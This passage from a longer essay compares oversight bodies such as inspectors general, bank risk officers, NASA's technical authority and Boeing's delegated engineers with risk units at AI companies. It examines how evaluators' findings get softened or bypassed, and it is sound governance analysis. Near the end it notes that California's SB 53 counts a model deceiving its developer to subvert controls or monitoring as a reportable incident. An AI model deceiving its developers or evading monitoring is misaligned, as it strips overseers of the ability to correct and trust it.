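Some employees of Charles Edwards, acting inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, thought his interest in the permanent job "went beyond proper ambition", according to POGO's *Senate Subcommittee Slams Former Acting Homeland Security IG*. In April 2014 a Senate subcommittee reported that he had altered or delayed reports to accommodate senior officials in the department (Federal News Network). It also criticised his friendships with officials his office was supposed to oversee. The department's secretary put him on leave.

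The evidence is weaker on one of the most serious allegations. The subcommittee found that someone had changed or removed information between the draft and final versions of a report on the Secret Service. But it did not substantiate the allegations about Edwards's role in the changes or his motive, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Senate report criticizes former DHS watchdog*.

People who work in these offices disagree about whether acting heads are generally less independent. In a GAO survey published in 2018, some permanent inspectors general and staff argued that acting inspectors general are just as independent, because they have the same powers, meet the same standards and have usually made their careers in such offices. The inspectors general's council told Senate leaders in 2016 that a permanent appointee has more authority to set policy and will inevitably seem more independent.

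These are opinions. One way to test them would be to compare drafts with final reports in the same office before and after a permanent head arrived. Simply comparing the reports of acting and permanent heads would be a weaker test, because long vacancies may be more common at agencies that are already in trouble, which would affect the reports whoever was in charge.

Some acting heads do speak out. René Rocque became acting inspector general at the Education Department in January 2025, after President Trump fired her boss. In May she told House committees that the department had unreasonably denied or repeatedly delayed her office's requests for information about the effects of its staff cuts. She later lost the post, which the advocacy group Public Citizen calls retaliation. Her case suggests that candour may be easier to punish when the post is temporary.

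Since Congress tightened the rules in 2022, a deputy normally takes over when an inspector general at one of the larger agencies leaves. The president can choose someone else only if that person has recently worked in an inspector general's office, and must give Congress 30 days' notice. This keeps out complete outsiders, but a deputy can want the permanent job as much as Edwards did.

### Joseph Cuffari and access to records

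Arguments over softened reports continued at the Department of Homeland Security after the Senate confirmed a permanent inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, in 2019. In April 2022 The New York Times reported that his office had cut damaging findings from draft reports on domestic violence and sexual misconduct by the department's officers. Cuffari had objected that one passage second-guessed disciplinary decisions without the full facts. Cutting it could have been a legitimate correction, but it also removed criticism of the department.

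The inspectors general's council has a committee that investigates council members, and Cuffari came into conflict with it. The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* stresses that the conflict followed many reports in which he criticised the Biden administration's border policies. House Republicans asked GAO to examine the committee. In May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, GAO recommended several changes to improve and standardise the committee's reporting and other procedures.

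Cuffari later used his reporting line to Congress to complain about the department. In a March 2026 letter, which Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached to one of his own, he told six committee leaders that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. He listed 11 cases. In one, the immigration enforcement agency cut off access to a database his staff had used for about ten years. In another, his staff needed the department to complete a formality before they could see intelligence relevant to the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump. The department would not do so, even though the agency that owned the material had approved their access.

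The department's general counsel wanted more justification for each request and suggested that the inspector general's office might go on "fishing expeditions". Cuffari replied that he had never asked for unlimited access, and that the law allows only two exceptions to his right to see records. The first applies when a statute expressly limits an inspector general's access. The second lets the secretary restrict access or stop a project to protect sensitive interests such as national security, but she must give him her reasons in writing, and he must tell Congress whether he agrees.

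Cuffari said no secretary had ever sent him such a notice. Officials had instead refused or delayed requests one at a time. This kept records from his staff without producing a signed decision that Congress could question. A duty to explain refusals does little if officials can avoid issuing formal ones. Segarra's boss at the New York Fed similarly preferred to persuade her to change her mind rather than overrule her on file.

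An auditor with only partial access can still depend on the people being audited. The department's airport security agency gave Cuffari's staff extracts from a database but no direct access, so they could not check whether the extracts were accurate. A risk unit at an AI company would have the same problem if a launch team chose which test logs the unit saw.

### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025), or 18 by the Congressional Research Service's count. According to a letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025), they received emails saying their positions were "terminated, effective immediately" because of "changing priorities". The law required Trump to give Congress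 30 days' notice and a substantive reason for each removal. He told reporters that some people thought some of the inspectors general were unfair or were not doing their jobs, and called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do".

Several of the fired inspectors general sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, writing "That much is obvious" (Spector). But she refused to reinstate them while the case continued. The president could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, and she held that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)).

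The protection therefore amounts to a month's delay and a written explanation. An inspector general with an awkward report nearly finished could still use the month to publish it or brief Congress. Immediate dismissal takes away that chance, and the ruling did not restore it. The protection is strongest against a president who would find the explanation embarrassing.

Some of the replacements had closer ties to the people they oversee. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that the new inspector general for Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. She also chairs the council of inspectors general. Some offices now have political appointees in other management posts, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a marked break with past practice.

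It is harder to tell whether the remaining staff report less frankly. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that inspectors general in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than their average for 2020 to 2024. But their offices had also lost an average of 19% of their staff since December 2024. The three offices that lost the most, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, of 54% to 59%.

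Smaller staffs could explain most of the average decline even if no one became more timid. Fear could still have changed which programmes the offices audited or how they worded the results, and a count of reports would not show either change. The figures are better evidence that a government can weaken oversight by cutting the offices' staff, even when the duty to report stays in force.

### Which of these protections a risk unit at an AI company has

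OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the best-documented position of any risk unit at an AI company. The table compares it with an inspector general at one of the larger federal agencies.

| Protection | Inspector general | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
| Against removal | The president owes Congress 30 days' notice and a reason | Leadership appoints members for one-year terms and can let the terms lapse |
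| Own budget | A separate account, and Congress sees the original request | None set out in Appendix B |
| Publication | The office posts its own reports | The company publishes its reasoning for major releases and may redact it |
| Access to records | A legal right to nearly all of them | The group receives two reports and can ask for more evidence |
| A reply | The agency must issue a decision on each audit finding | Leadership must justify accepting a covered model's risks, but need not answer the group |
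| Second body | Reports go to Congress as a matter of routine | The board's committee can require reports from leadership |

The group is weaker on every row, and on removal it resembles an acting inspector general. A member whose term ends each year is in effect always reapplying for the job, to the people whose launches the group reviews. A member with a secure senior post elsewhere in the company may not mind losing the seat, but that post also depends on leadership.

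Government agencies with boards are a closer model for a company than the presidency is. Since 2010, removing an inspector general at such an agency has required the written agreement of two-thirds of the board. GAO asked the 26 inspectors general affected, and 20 said the rule strengthened their independence. Fourteen said the same of reporting to the whole board instead of its chair. They were judging their own independence, so their answers aren't evidence that their reports became franker. OpenAI could similarly let leadership nominate the advisory group's members but require the company's directors to approve any removal or non-renewal.

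Members of the group should face even less personal threat if every recommendation went to the board's committee automatically, along with leadership's answer, because no one would have to decide to go over the chief executive's head. Anthropic's older policy came close to this, since the board and the Trust received the capability report and any feedback before the company went ahead. But the committee would have to read what it received, and it might give less attention to a pile of routine recommendations than to one seven-day letter.

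Access to records may matter more at an AI company than at most agencies. An inspector general can often check a programme against receipts, contracts and interviews with outsiders, but almost everything known about an unreleased model is on the company's computers. If the advisory group sees only the reports that staff prepare for it, what it passes on may still be incomplete even when its members are candid.

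A company's board is also a less independent audience than Congress. Legislators from the opposing party gain from exposing an agency's failures. Directors share responsibility for the company and may suffer if a launch is delayed, so they may not want to hear an evaluator's warning about a danger.

### Internal audit for AI developers

An internal audit department would give the board a source of information outside the chain that produces the evaluations. Schuett argues for one in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, starting from the point that these models are hard to assess because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. He also writes that developers did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk.

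Internal auditors would not need to repeat the evaluators' tests. In the hypothetical case with the 40 hacking tasks, an auditor could ask whether the team had planned a second run, who decided to drop the five suspect tasks, and whether anyone had agreed beforehand on the rule for dropping them. These questions cover missing tests and altered drafts, which a board would otherwise find hardest to see.

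Besides the risk of capture by senior management, Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction and that their benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. This is a serious constraint because few people know how to elicit a model's full abilities, and most who do already work for the developers or outside evaluators.

By December 2025 the proposal had moved on to practical design, and Gomez and colleagues examined what the auditors should cover, how much technical information they need, how often they should audit, and whether the company should employ them directly or hire an outside firm. An outside firm's staff depend less on the company's managers for their careers, but hiring one gives more people access to secrets that rivals and hostile governments would like to steal. With about 110 days between major releases, an annual audit would cover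 three launches, all after they had happened. Auditing before each launch would be more useful to the board, but the auditors would then face the same deadline as the evaluators.

The European code mentions a head of internal audit, which makes the idea easier for a company to adopt, though the code lets the company choose another arrangement. Gomez and colleagues still treated most of the practical questions as open.

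Norman and colleagues' experiment is directly relevant because its participants were internal auditors reporting to a board committee, as Schuett recommends. An AI company that hires auditors but lets the executives they audit control their pay and promotion could get lower estimates of risk than those executives would have heard privately. It would do better to have the board's committee set the chief auditor's pay, approve any dismissal and routinely receive every report, so that reporting bad news to the committee is a normal part of the job.

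## Whether power to stop changes what is reported

If evaluators hold findings back because leadership can refuse their advice, giving them the power to halt an activity seems like the obvious solution. A direct test would give some risk units this power, leave others as advisers, and compare what each group reports. The available evidence is less direct and comes from banks, a space shuttle accident, and an aircraft maker whose own engineers approved designs on the government's behalf.

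### Strong risk officers and bank losses

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the risk functions of 72 American bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. Together they held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Four parts of the score concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people there, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

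Risk here means the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. The table shows how much smaller that fall was when a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an ordinary bank and a clearly strong one.

| Comparison | Reduction in the falls |
|---|---|
| Between banks, 1995–2010 | 5.4%, or from 4.7% to about 4.4% |
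| Within the same bank over time, 1995–2010 | 13.2%, or from 4.7% to about 4.1% |
| Between banks in 2007 and 2008, using scores from before the crisis | 10.6% |

Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, so the officer may not be the reason it is safer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks.

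Comparing each bank with itself rules out the influence of any caution that stays constant, but a bank that becomes more cautious may both cut its risks and promote its risk officer. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Higher predicted scores were still linked to smaller losses. This makes a real effect more likely, though banks of similar size may also have changed in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli think the link partly reflects a real effect and partly reflects banks' caution.

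None of the six ingredients measures whether the risk officer could block a trade. A highly paid officer who sits with the executives may have real authority because the chief executive listens to them, even without formal authority. The study therefore supports giving risk officers standing, but provides little evidence about a veto.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom banks' risk officers reported to. They had basic data on 372 American banks but enough detail about reporting lines for only 85, whose shares lost 26% on average from July 2007 to the end of 2008. After adjusting for other differences, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

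These huge differences rest on only 13 of the 85 banks. Seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the reporting line from whatever led a bank to choose it. Simply giving the risk officer a seat among the executives made no significant difference. Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns unless the committee met often. In the main estimates, the break-even point was between six and seven meetings a year.

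Both studies measure how banks fared, not what their risk officers reported. A bank could have lost less because its officers reported more frankly, or because its executives acted on the kind of reports that executives at other banks ignored.

### Archegos: limits that nobody enforced

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos Capital Management collapsed in March 2021, although the bank's staff had seen the danger and written it down. Archegos, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, had made large bets on shares in a few companies through swaps, contracts that pay out as if the client owned the shares. The bank held collateral, called margin, to protect itself, but it held far too little.

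Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) drew on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents and other records. Four directors oversaw the investigation, which a law firm conducted. A board overseeing an inquiry into its own bank has some reason to find the fault below board level, but the report quotes enough figures and messages for readers to judge much of it themselves.

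A risk team inside the trading business set the margin for Archegos, and an independent credit risk team set two limits on how much the bank could lose if Archegos failed. The estimate of the largest likely loss had a limit of $20 million but was almost $530 million by August 2020. The loss in a simulated market crash had a limit of $250 million but was $828 million by late July.

The business then asked to replace the simulated crash with a milder "Bad Week". The independent team agreed, but Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit. The following February, just after lowering its own credit rating for Archegos, the bank raised both limits, to $50 million and $500 million. Staff had some grounds for distrusting the measure behind the $50 million limit, because the bank had changed how it was calculated, but they had no such grounds for distrusting the other.

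A committee of senior executives discussed Archegos in September 2020 and set no deadline for reducing the risk. It did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021. The table separates information that reached people who could act on it from information that stopped before reaching them.

| What someone knew | How far it went |
|---|---|
| Archegos was far over its limits | Senior managers saw this in weekly reports and at the committee, and did little |
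| The business's risk team lacked experienced people willing to push back | A credit analyst told his supervisor, who agreed, and the team assured them it was making progress |
| Under the margin rules for Archegos's other account, the client would owe $3 billion more | Engineers told the head of the business's risk team, and the inquiry found no evidence that he told the independent team |
| Archegos held similar bets at other banks | The analyst warned his superiors, but nobody raised it at the March committee meeting |

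More candour would have helped with the $3 billion figure and Archegos's bets at other banks. The committee decided in March that the bank should ask Archegos for $250 million if it kept stalling. Nobody who attended could later explain where that number came from, and a member who had heard the $3 billion figure might have objected. But the breached limits were reported to these executives, who had months to respond and failed to do so adequately.

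By then the independent team could also stop payments to Archegos. From about February, any payment needed explicit approval from both the business and the independent team. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion, and both approved all of it. Archegos may have been entitled to that money, since its bets had gained value, but the bank could have demanded more margin on three days' notice and did not.

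The independent team fairly clearly held back because it had absorbed the business's priorities, and a risk unit that has done so will use a veto the way the business would. The team had itself argued for a temporary exception to a limit, saying that a sudden demand for margin could damage an important client relationship. When it proposed asking for $1 billion, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million.

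The committee's rules made escalation less likely because they sent a case to the investment bank's chief executive only if members disagreed. Members mostly deferred to whoever ran the business under discussion, so they rarely disagreed, and cases usually stayed with the committee. The group's chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters that "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated", according to Fortune (2021). The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March, two days before the default.

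A rule that escalated every large breach after a fixed number of weeks would have applied whether or not anyone was willing to object. A limit that automatically blocked new trades would have been a stronger control. The bank had no such limit, and it let Archegos add $1.48 billion of bets in its last two weeks.

### Columbia: engineers who could not get a photograph

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and struck the left wing, breaking the panels that protected it from heat. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing and destroyed it, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that how NASA was run contributed as much to the accident as the foam did.

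Foam had come off shuttles on earlier flights. Early in the programme, designers had considered it a serious danger to the shuttle's fragile heat protection, according to *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report. But shuttles kept returning with damage that technicians could repair, and managers came to think of foam as a maintenance problem.

Film of the launch showed the strike but not what it had done to the wing. Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the film, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale whether the military could photograph Columbia in orbit. Hale had the necessary security clearance, knew the procedure, and took up the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to NASA (2011). A manager at a contractor made a second request. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, made a third through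 his own engineering managers.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for pictures. She did not find the engineers who wanted them, and NASA withdrew its request to the military. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later told investigators that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

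His team had been told to show a "mandatory" need for pictures. To get them, the engineers had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without the pictures. They had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally made people prove that it was safe. Staff at the FDA's drug safety office faced a similar burden when they asked for a warning on a drug already on sale.

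Without pictures, the engineers used a computer model that NASA had built from tests with small pieces of debris. One of their slides gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 for the test debris, so they were applying the model to a piece 640 times larger than those it was based on. The comparison was near the bottom of the slide, while the title emphasised that the test data were conservative, meaning that they tended to overstate damage.

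The engineers concluded, with many reservations, that Columbia could return safely. A manager who had heard their briefing on 24 January passed the conclusion to Ham's team but left out most of the reservations, so senior managers had no warning to override. The board's text, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

Stop authority would have been little use to Rocha, because the shuttle was already in orbit and had to come down eventually. He needed the power to order a photograph. He might not have needed any more than that, since few managers would ignore a picture of a hole in the wing. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but might have been possible if NASA had learned of the damage early in the flight.

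An evaluator at an AI company can be in the same position. She suspects a model has a dangerous ability, needs two more weeks of computing time to demonstrate it, and has to justify that time with results she doesn't yet have. Giving the risk unit its own budget for tests would remove that obstacle without giving the unit power to block anything.

### NASA's technical authority after the accident

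The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA. It recalled that, after the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, an earlier commission had criticised a "silent safety" programme that lacked resources, independence and authority, and it found that many of those weaknesses remained. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. Warwick reported that a member of the board, Stephen Turcotte, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

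This power is narrower than a veto over launches. A manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would need a waiver from someone with no stake in the launch date, but could still make any decision the requirements did not cover.

NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, then spread it among its field centres and their engineers. The people who hold it are paid from outside the budgets of the projects they check. They can escalate a disagreement as far as the NASA administrator, who makes the final decision.

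In June 2006, at the review before the second shuttle flight after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because they were worried about foam on another part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal because they saw more a risk to the vehicle than to the astronauts, who could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew in July and landed safely.

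The safe landing does not show that Griffin was right, just as earlier landings had not shown that foam was harmless. For the question of candour, the landing matters less than the fact that two senior officials put an unwelcome recommendation in writing when they knew the administrator could refuse it. They held secure, prominent posts at a time when the whole agency was thinking about foam, advantages that an engineer in Rocha's position in 2003 did not have.

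### Boeing's engineers with the regulator's powers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave some Boeing employees formal power over Boeing's own products. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises companies to run certification units. Engineers in Boeing's unit stay on Boeing's payroll but act for the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the safety rules. An engineer who is not satisfied can withhold approval, and Boeing cannot then properly treat that item as approved.

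The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In its September 2020 report, the House transportation committee disclosed a survey of these engineers that Boeing ran in 2016, while the MAX was being certified. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

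The survey does not show how often engineers gave in, since an engineer may feel pressed and still refuse to sign. It may also overstate how common pressure was, because people who felt none may not have replied. We cannot compare the 39% with the figures for chief auditors, because the questions were different. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the power to refuse frees people to speak. If anything, that power gave managers a reason to pressure engineers, since a manager in a hurry needs the signature of someone who can withhold it but can ignore someone who only advises.

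In August 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million, alleging among other things that Boeing managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on members of the unit. Later that year Congress tightened the rules on interfering with members of such units and required a panel of outside experts to review how manufacturers used these powers.

By the time the panel reported in February 2024, Boeing had reorganised the unit so that its members answered less to the managers whose work they checked. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs. It also found a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety culture and what other employees experienced.

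Pay and furlough rankings are effective threats and hard to police because they are ordinary personnel decisions. A manager can rank a troublesome engineer a few places lower and give a plausible reason. So if an AI company gives its evaluators stop authority but lets the head of research set their bonuses, the evaluators will probably keep much of their earlier caution about what they report.

### What people stop telling a unit with a veto

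A risk unit depends on other people for much of what it knows, and they may tell it less when it can stop their work. Job protection would not solve this problem.

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira analysed how a company board's power to interfere affects what the chief executive tells it. The board both advises and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board also becomes better able to interfere with his plans. A more independent board is more likely to interfere, so he has more reason to withhold information from it. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a less independent board, because he will tell it more.

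Suppose a team training a model notices odd behaviour and wonders whether to tell the risk unit. Early help with the problem is worth 10 to the team, and it would lose 100 from a halt. If the unit can only advise, the team thinks there is a 5% chance that telling it will lead to a halt, so the expected loss is 5 and the team reports the behaviour. If the unit has a veto and the chance rises to 20%, the expected loss is 20, and the team waits to see whether the behaviour goes away.

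Dessein finds that a boss often does better to let a well-informed adviser decide, but his model doesn't include this loss because the adviser knows the same amount whoever decides. Aghion and Tirole's model has the opposite implication from Adams and Ferreira's, because people investigate harder when they have the right to decide. A veto might then lead a risk unit to run more of its own tests while hearing less from everyone else. That could work well for biology evaluations, which the unit can run itself on a finished model, but it would work poorly for a training run, where the people running it are usually the first to see something strange.

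Adams and Ferreira also considered countries where companies have two boards, one to manage and one to supervise. Separating advice from monitoring removes the chief executive's reason to withhold information from his advisers, so a tougher supervisory board does less harm. An AI company could copy this by having one group help developers with early problems and another decide at fixed points whether a model may go ahead. The advisers would need some freedom to keep what they hear to themselves, or developers would treat both groups as one. But that freedom would be hard to defend if the advisers had known of a danger that later caused an accident.

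The more reliable remedy is to depend less on people volunteering information. If the unit can read training logs and monitoring alerts directly, a team gains little by keeping quiet, though it may still decide what to log.

### Blame, capture and bypass

Someone who can stop a launch also shares the blame for letting it go ahead. After Archegos, Credit Suisse removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to BNN Bloomberg. Those it dismissed included both risk and business staff.

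Blame can make a unit with the power to stop launches too quick to use it or too slow. Let *B* be what an evaluator suffers for approving a model that proves dangerous, and *D* what she suffers for halting one that proves safe. She does best for herself by halting the launch when the chance of danger exceeds *D*/(*B* + *D*). If *B* is 90 and *D* is 10, she halts at anything above 10%. If *D* is 60 because the model is a flagship product, she halts only above 40%. Neither threshold depends on how much harm the model could do to anyone else. The power to halt also gives her a new reason to slant her report, because it will be used to judge her own decision as well as the developers' work.

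A unit that can hold up a launch is also more worth capturing, because executives will care who is on it. They may not care who sits on a committee that only advises. When the head of Credit Suisse's in-business risk team died in 2020, the bank replaced him with a sales executive who had looked after Archegos for years and continued to do so. Under him, according to Credit Suisse, the bank weakened or delayed several measures to reduce the risk.

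Teams may also go around a stop authority. In December 2020 Credit Suisse moved Archegos's swaps to another of its legal entities, which had a higher limit on losses in a simulated crash. The move was part of a wider reorganisation, so it was not simply an attempt to avoid the lower limit, but it did place an oversized client under the higher one. At an AI company, the equivalent would be to call a release a "preview" or a training run an "experiment" when the unit's authority covers only launches. A stop authority therefore needs a definition of what it covers, and someone outside the launch team needs to apply that definition.

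### Designs between advice and a veto

A company can choose a design between a risk unit that leadership can ignore and one that can permanently block a product. Three such designs would each change the consequences of refusing the unit's advice.

| Design | If leadership does nothing | What it might do for reporting | The easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop that lapses unless a higher body confirms it | Work resumes when the time runs out | Staff can act on early evidence, because a mistake costs only days | Keep the higher body from meeting |
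| A written reply to every recommendation | The recommendation stays visibly unanswered | Staff learn whether anyone considered their finding | Send a stock reply |
| Disclosure of overrides | There is nothing to disclose until a formal refusal | Outsiders can see when advice was refused | Talk the unit out of its objection first |

In American federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. The judge can act on thin evidence because the order won't last. An evaluator with one worrying result could likewise pause a release for three days while the risk unit repeated the test and a board committee decided whether to extend the pause. Even if the unit did this before each of three releases a year, the company would lose nine days.

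A three-day pause works well for findings that staff would otherwise keep to themselves until they had more data, but it is too short for slow problems that need a laboratory study. It also brings back some of the difficulty that Adams and Ferreira describe, though a short pause should frighten developers less than a veto.

When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to say formally, in writing, whether the department will carry it out. The board can't force the department to act, but its investigators find out what happened to their advice, which the FDA's drug safety staff often did not. An AI company that adopted this rule would need a far shorter deadline, and the reply should come before the launch, while the risk unit can still object if the reply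 doesn't address its concern.

A duty to reply is a small burden and leaves leadership free to decide. For the same reason, it probably helps people least when they fear for their careers. It may even give managers a motive to prevent recommendations, as Segarra's boss tried to do.

British government departments have a long-standing procedure for disclosing when a minister overrides an official's objection. The senior official in each department answers to Parliament for its spending. If that official thinks a proposal is improper, unworkable or poor value, they can ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead. The minister then takes responsibility, the public auditor receives the papers, and the government normally publishes them.

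In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the head of the Cabinet Office, asked ministers for a formal direction before paying £3 million to the charity Kids Company, because he doubted that it was good value. Ministers gave the direction, and the charity closed in August, within days of receiving the money. Heaton's objection did not stop the payment, but it protected him from blame and let Parliament see that ministers had made the decision.

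Asking for a ministerial direction is safer than leaking because the official does not have to prove the minister wrong or break any rule. It still means confronting the minister, and in most years only a handful of officials have done it. Like any count of overrides, that number leaves out the objections that officials did not dare to raise.

An AI company would also have to decide who sees the disclosure. Publishing the reasons for a refusal could reveal a weakness in a model's safeguards, and evaluators might soften an objection if they knew customers would read it. The company could largely avoid both problems by sending the full papers to the board's safety committee and publishing only that an override occurred and the kind of risk involved.

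The designs can also make up for one another's weaknesses. If leadership must answer an objection in writing before a temporary stop expires, and the company must disclose any unanswered stop as an override, executives can't avoid the objection by letting the stop run out. The unit could still halt work for only a few days, so developers would have less reason to hide early results from it than from a unit that could end the project.

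## Routes around the chain of command

An evaluator whose managers have rejected or buried a finding may be able to take it to a compliance channel, a government office or an outside assessor. These routes could make internal reports franker even if hardly anyone uses them, because a manager who shortens a report has to consider that someone else may see the full version. They could also make reports more guarded, since a writer who thinks a regulator may read her memo has a reason to leave out anything she isn't sure of.

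### Reporting a breach of company policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, let staff anonymously report to the Responsible Scaling Officer that the company was breaking the policy. Anthropic promised to track and investigate reports, correct any breach it confirmed, record the correction and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The officer regularly told the board about serious cases and trends. If a report concerned the officer's own conduct, one or more directors could receive it instead.

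The officer also shared the final decision on releases with the chief executive, so a complaint about a release would often be a complaint about the officer. An employee who realised this could try to get the report to a director, but one who complained only that "the biology tests were rushed" would probably have been writing to someone who had accepted those tests.

The policy covered breaches, but a finding can get lost without a breach. In the earlier case of the 40 hacking tasks, dropping five suspect tasks breaks no rule unless the company has fixed the scoring in advance, and moving a bad result to an appendix doesn't break one either. A policy with fewer firm promises also leaves fewer breaches to report. If Anthropic did walk back its commitments to pause, as the Future of Life Institute argues, it also reduced what staff can report through this route.

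OpenAI's route is wider in one respect, because staff can raise concerns about how the company carries out its Preparedness Framework as well as about violations of it. They do this under a Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI published in October 2024. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The company promises to investigate, but the framework sets no threshold for when the board must be told about a report.

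Microsoft's framework offers anonymity and protection from retaliation through the company's ordinary complaint channels. The framework xAI adopted in August 2025 recognises that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publication lets employees read the rules without asking for a copy, which might attract attention.

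### California's protection for risk staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal rights. Its whistleblower section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which roughly describes a risk unit's staff. An engineer on a product team who notices the same risk has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports that an employer has broken the law.

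A protected employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another protected employee with the power to investigate or fix it. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's rules on frontier AI. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

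The second ground is probably more useful. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking the framework also breaks the law. An evaluator with one strange test result may not have reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger. But if she sees the company skip a test that its framework requires, she has a clear violation to report, and the skipped test would not appear in a report to leadership.

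If the company punishes her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof should help against retaliation disguised as an ordinary personnel decision. But a lawsuit takes years, and few people want to sue an employer they hope to stay with.

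The large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Every month, the company must update the person who used it on the investigation and any action taken, which addresses the belief that speaking up changes nothing. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, but an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

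SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so this section of the law does not protect a conversation with METR. One of OpenAI's October dismissals concerned that kind of contact.

### Duties that fall on the company

The rest of SB 53 covers what companies must publish and report. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework, and how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

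Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident in the definition require actual harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so whether it qualified depends on how one reads the deception clause.

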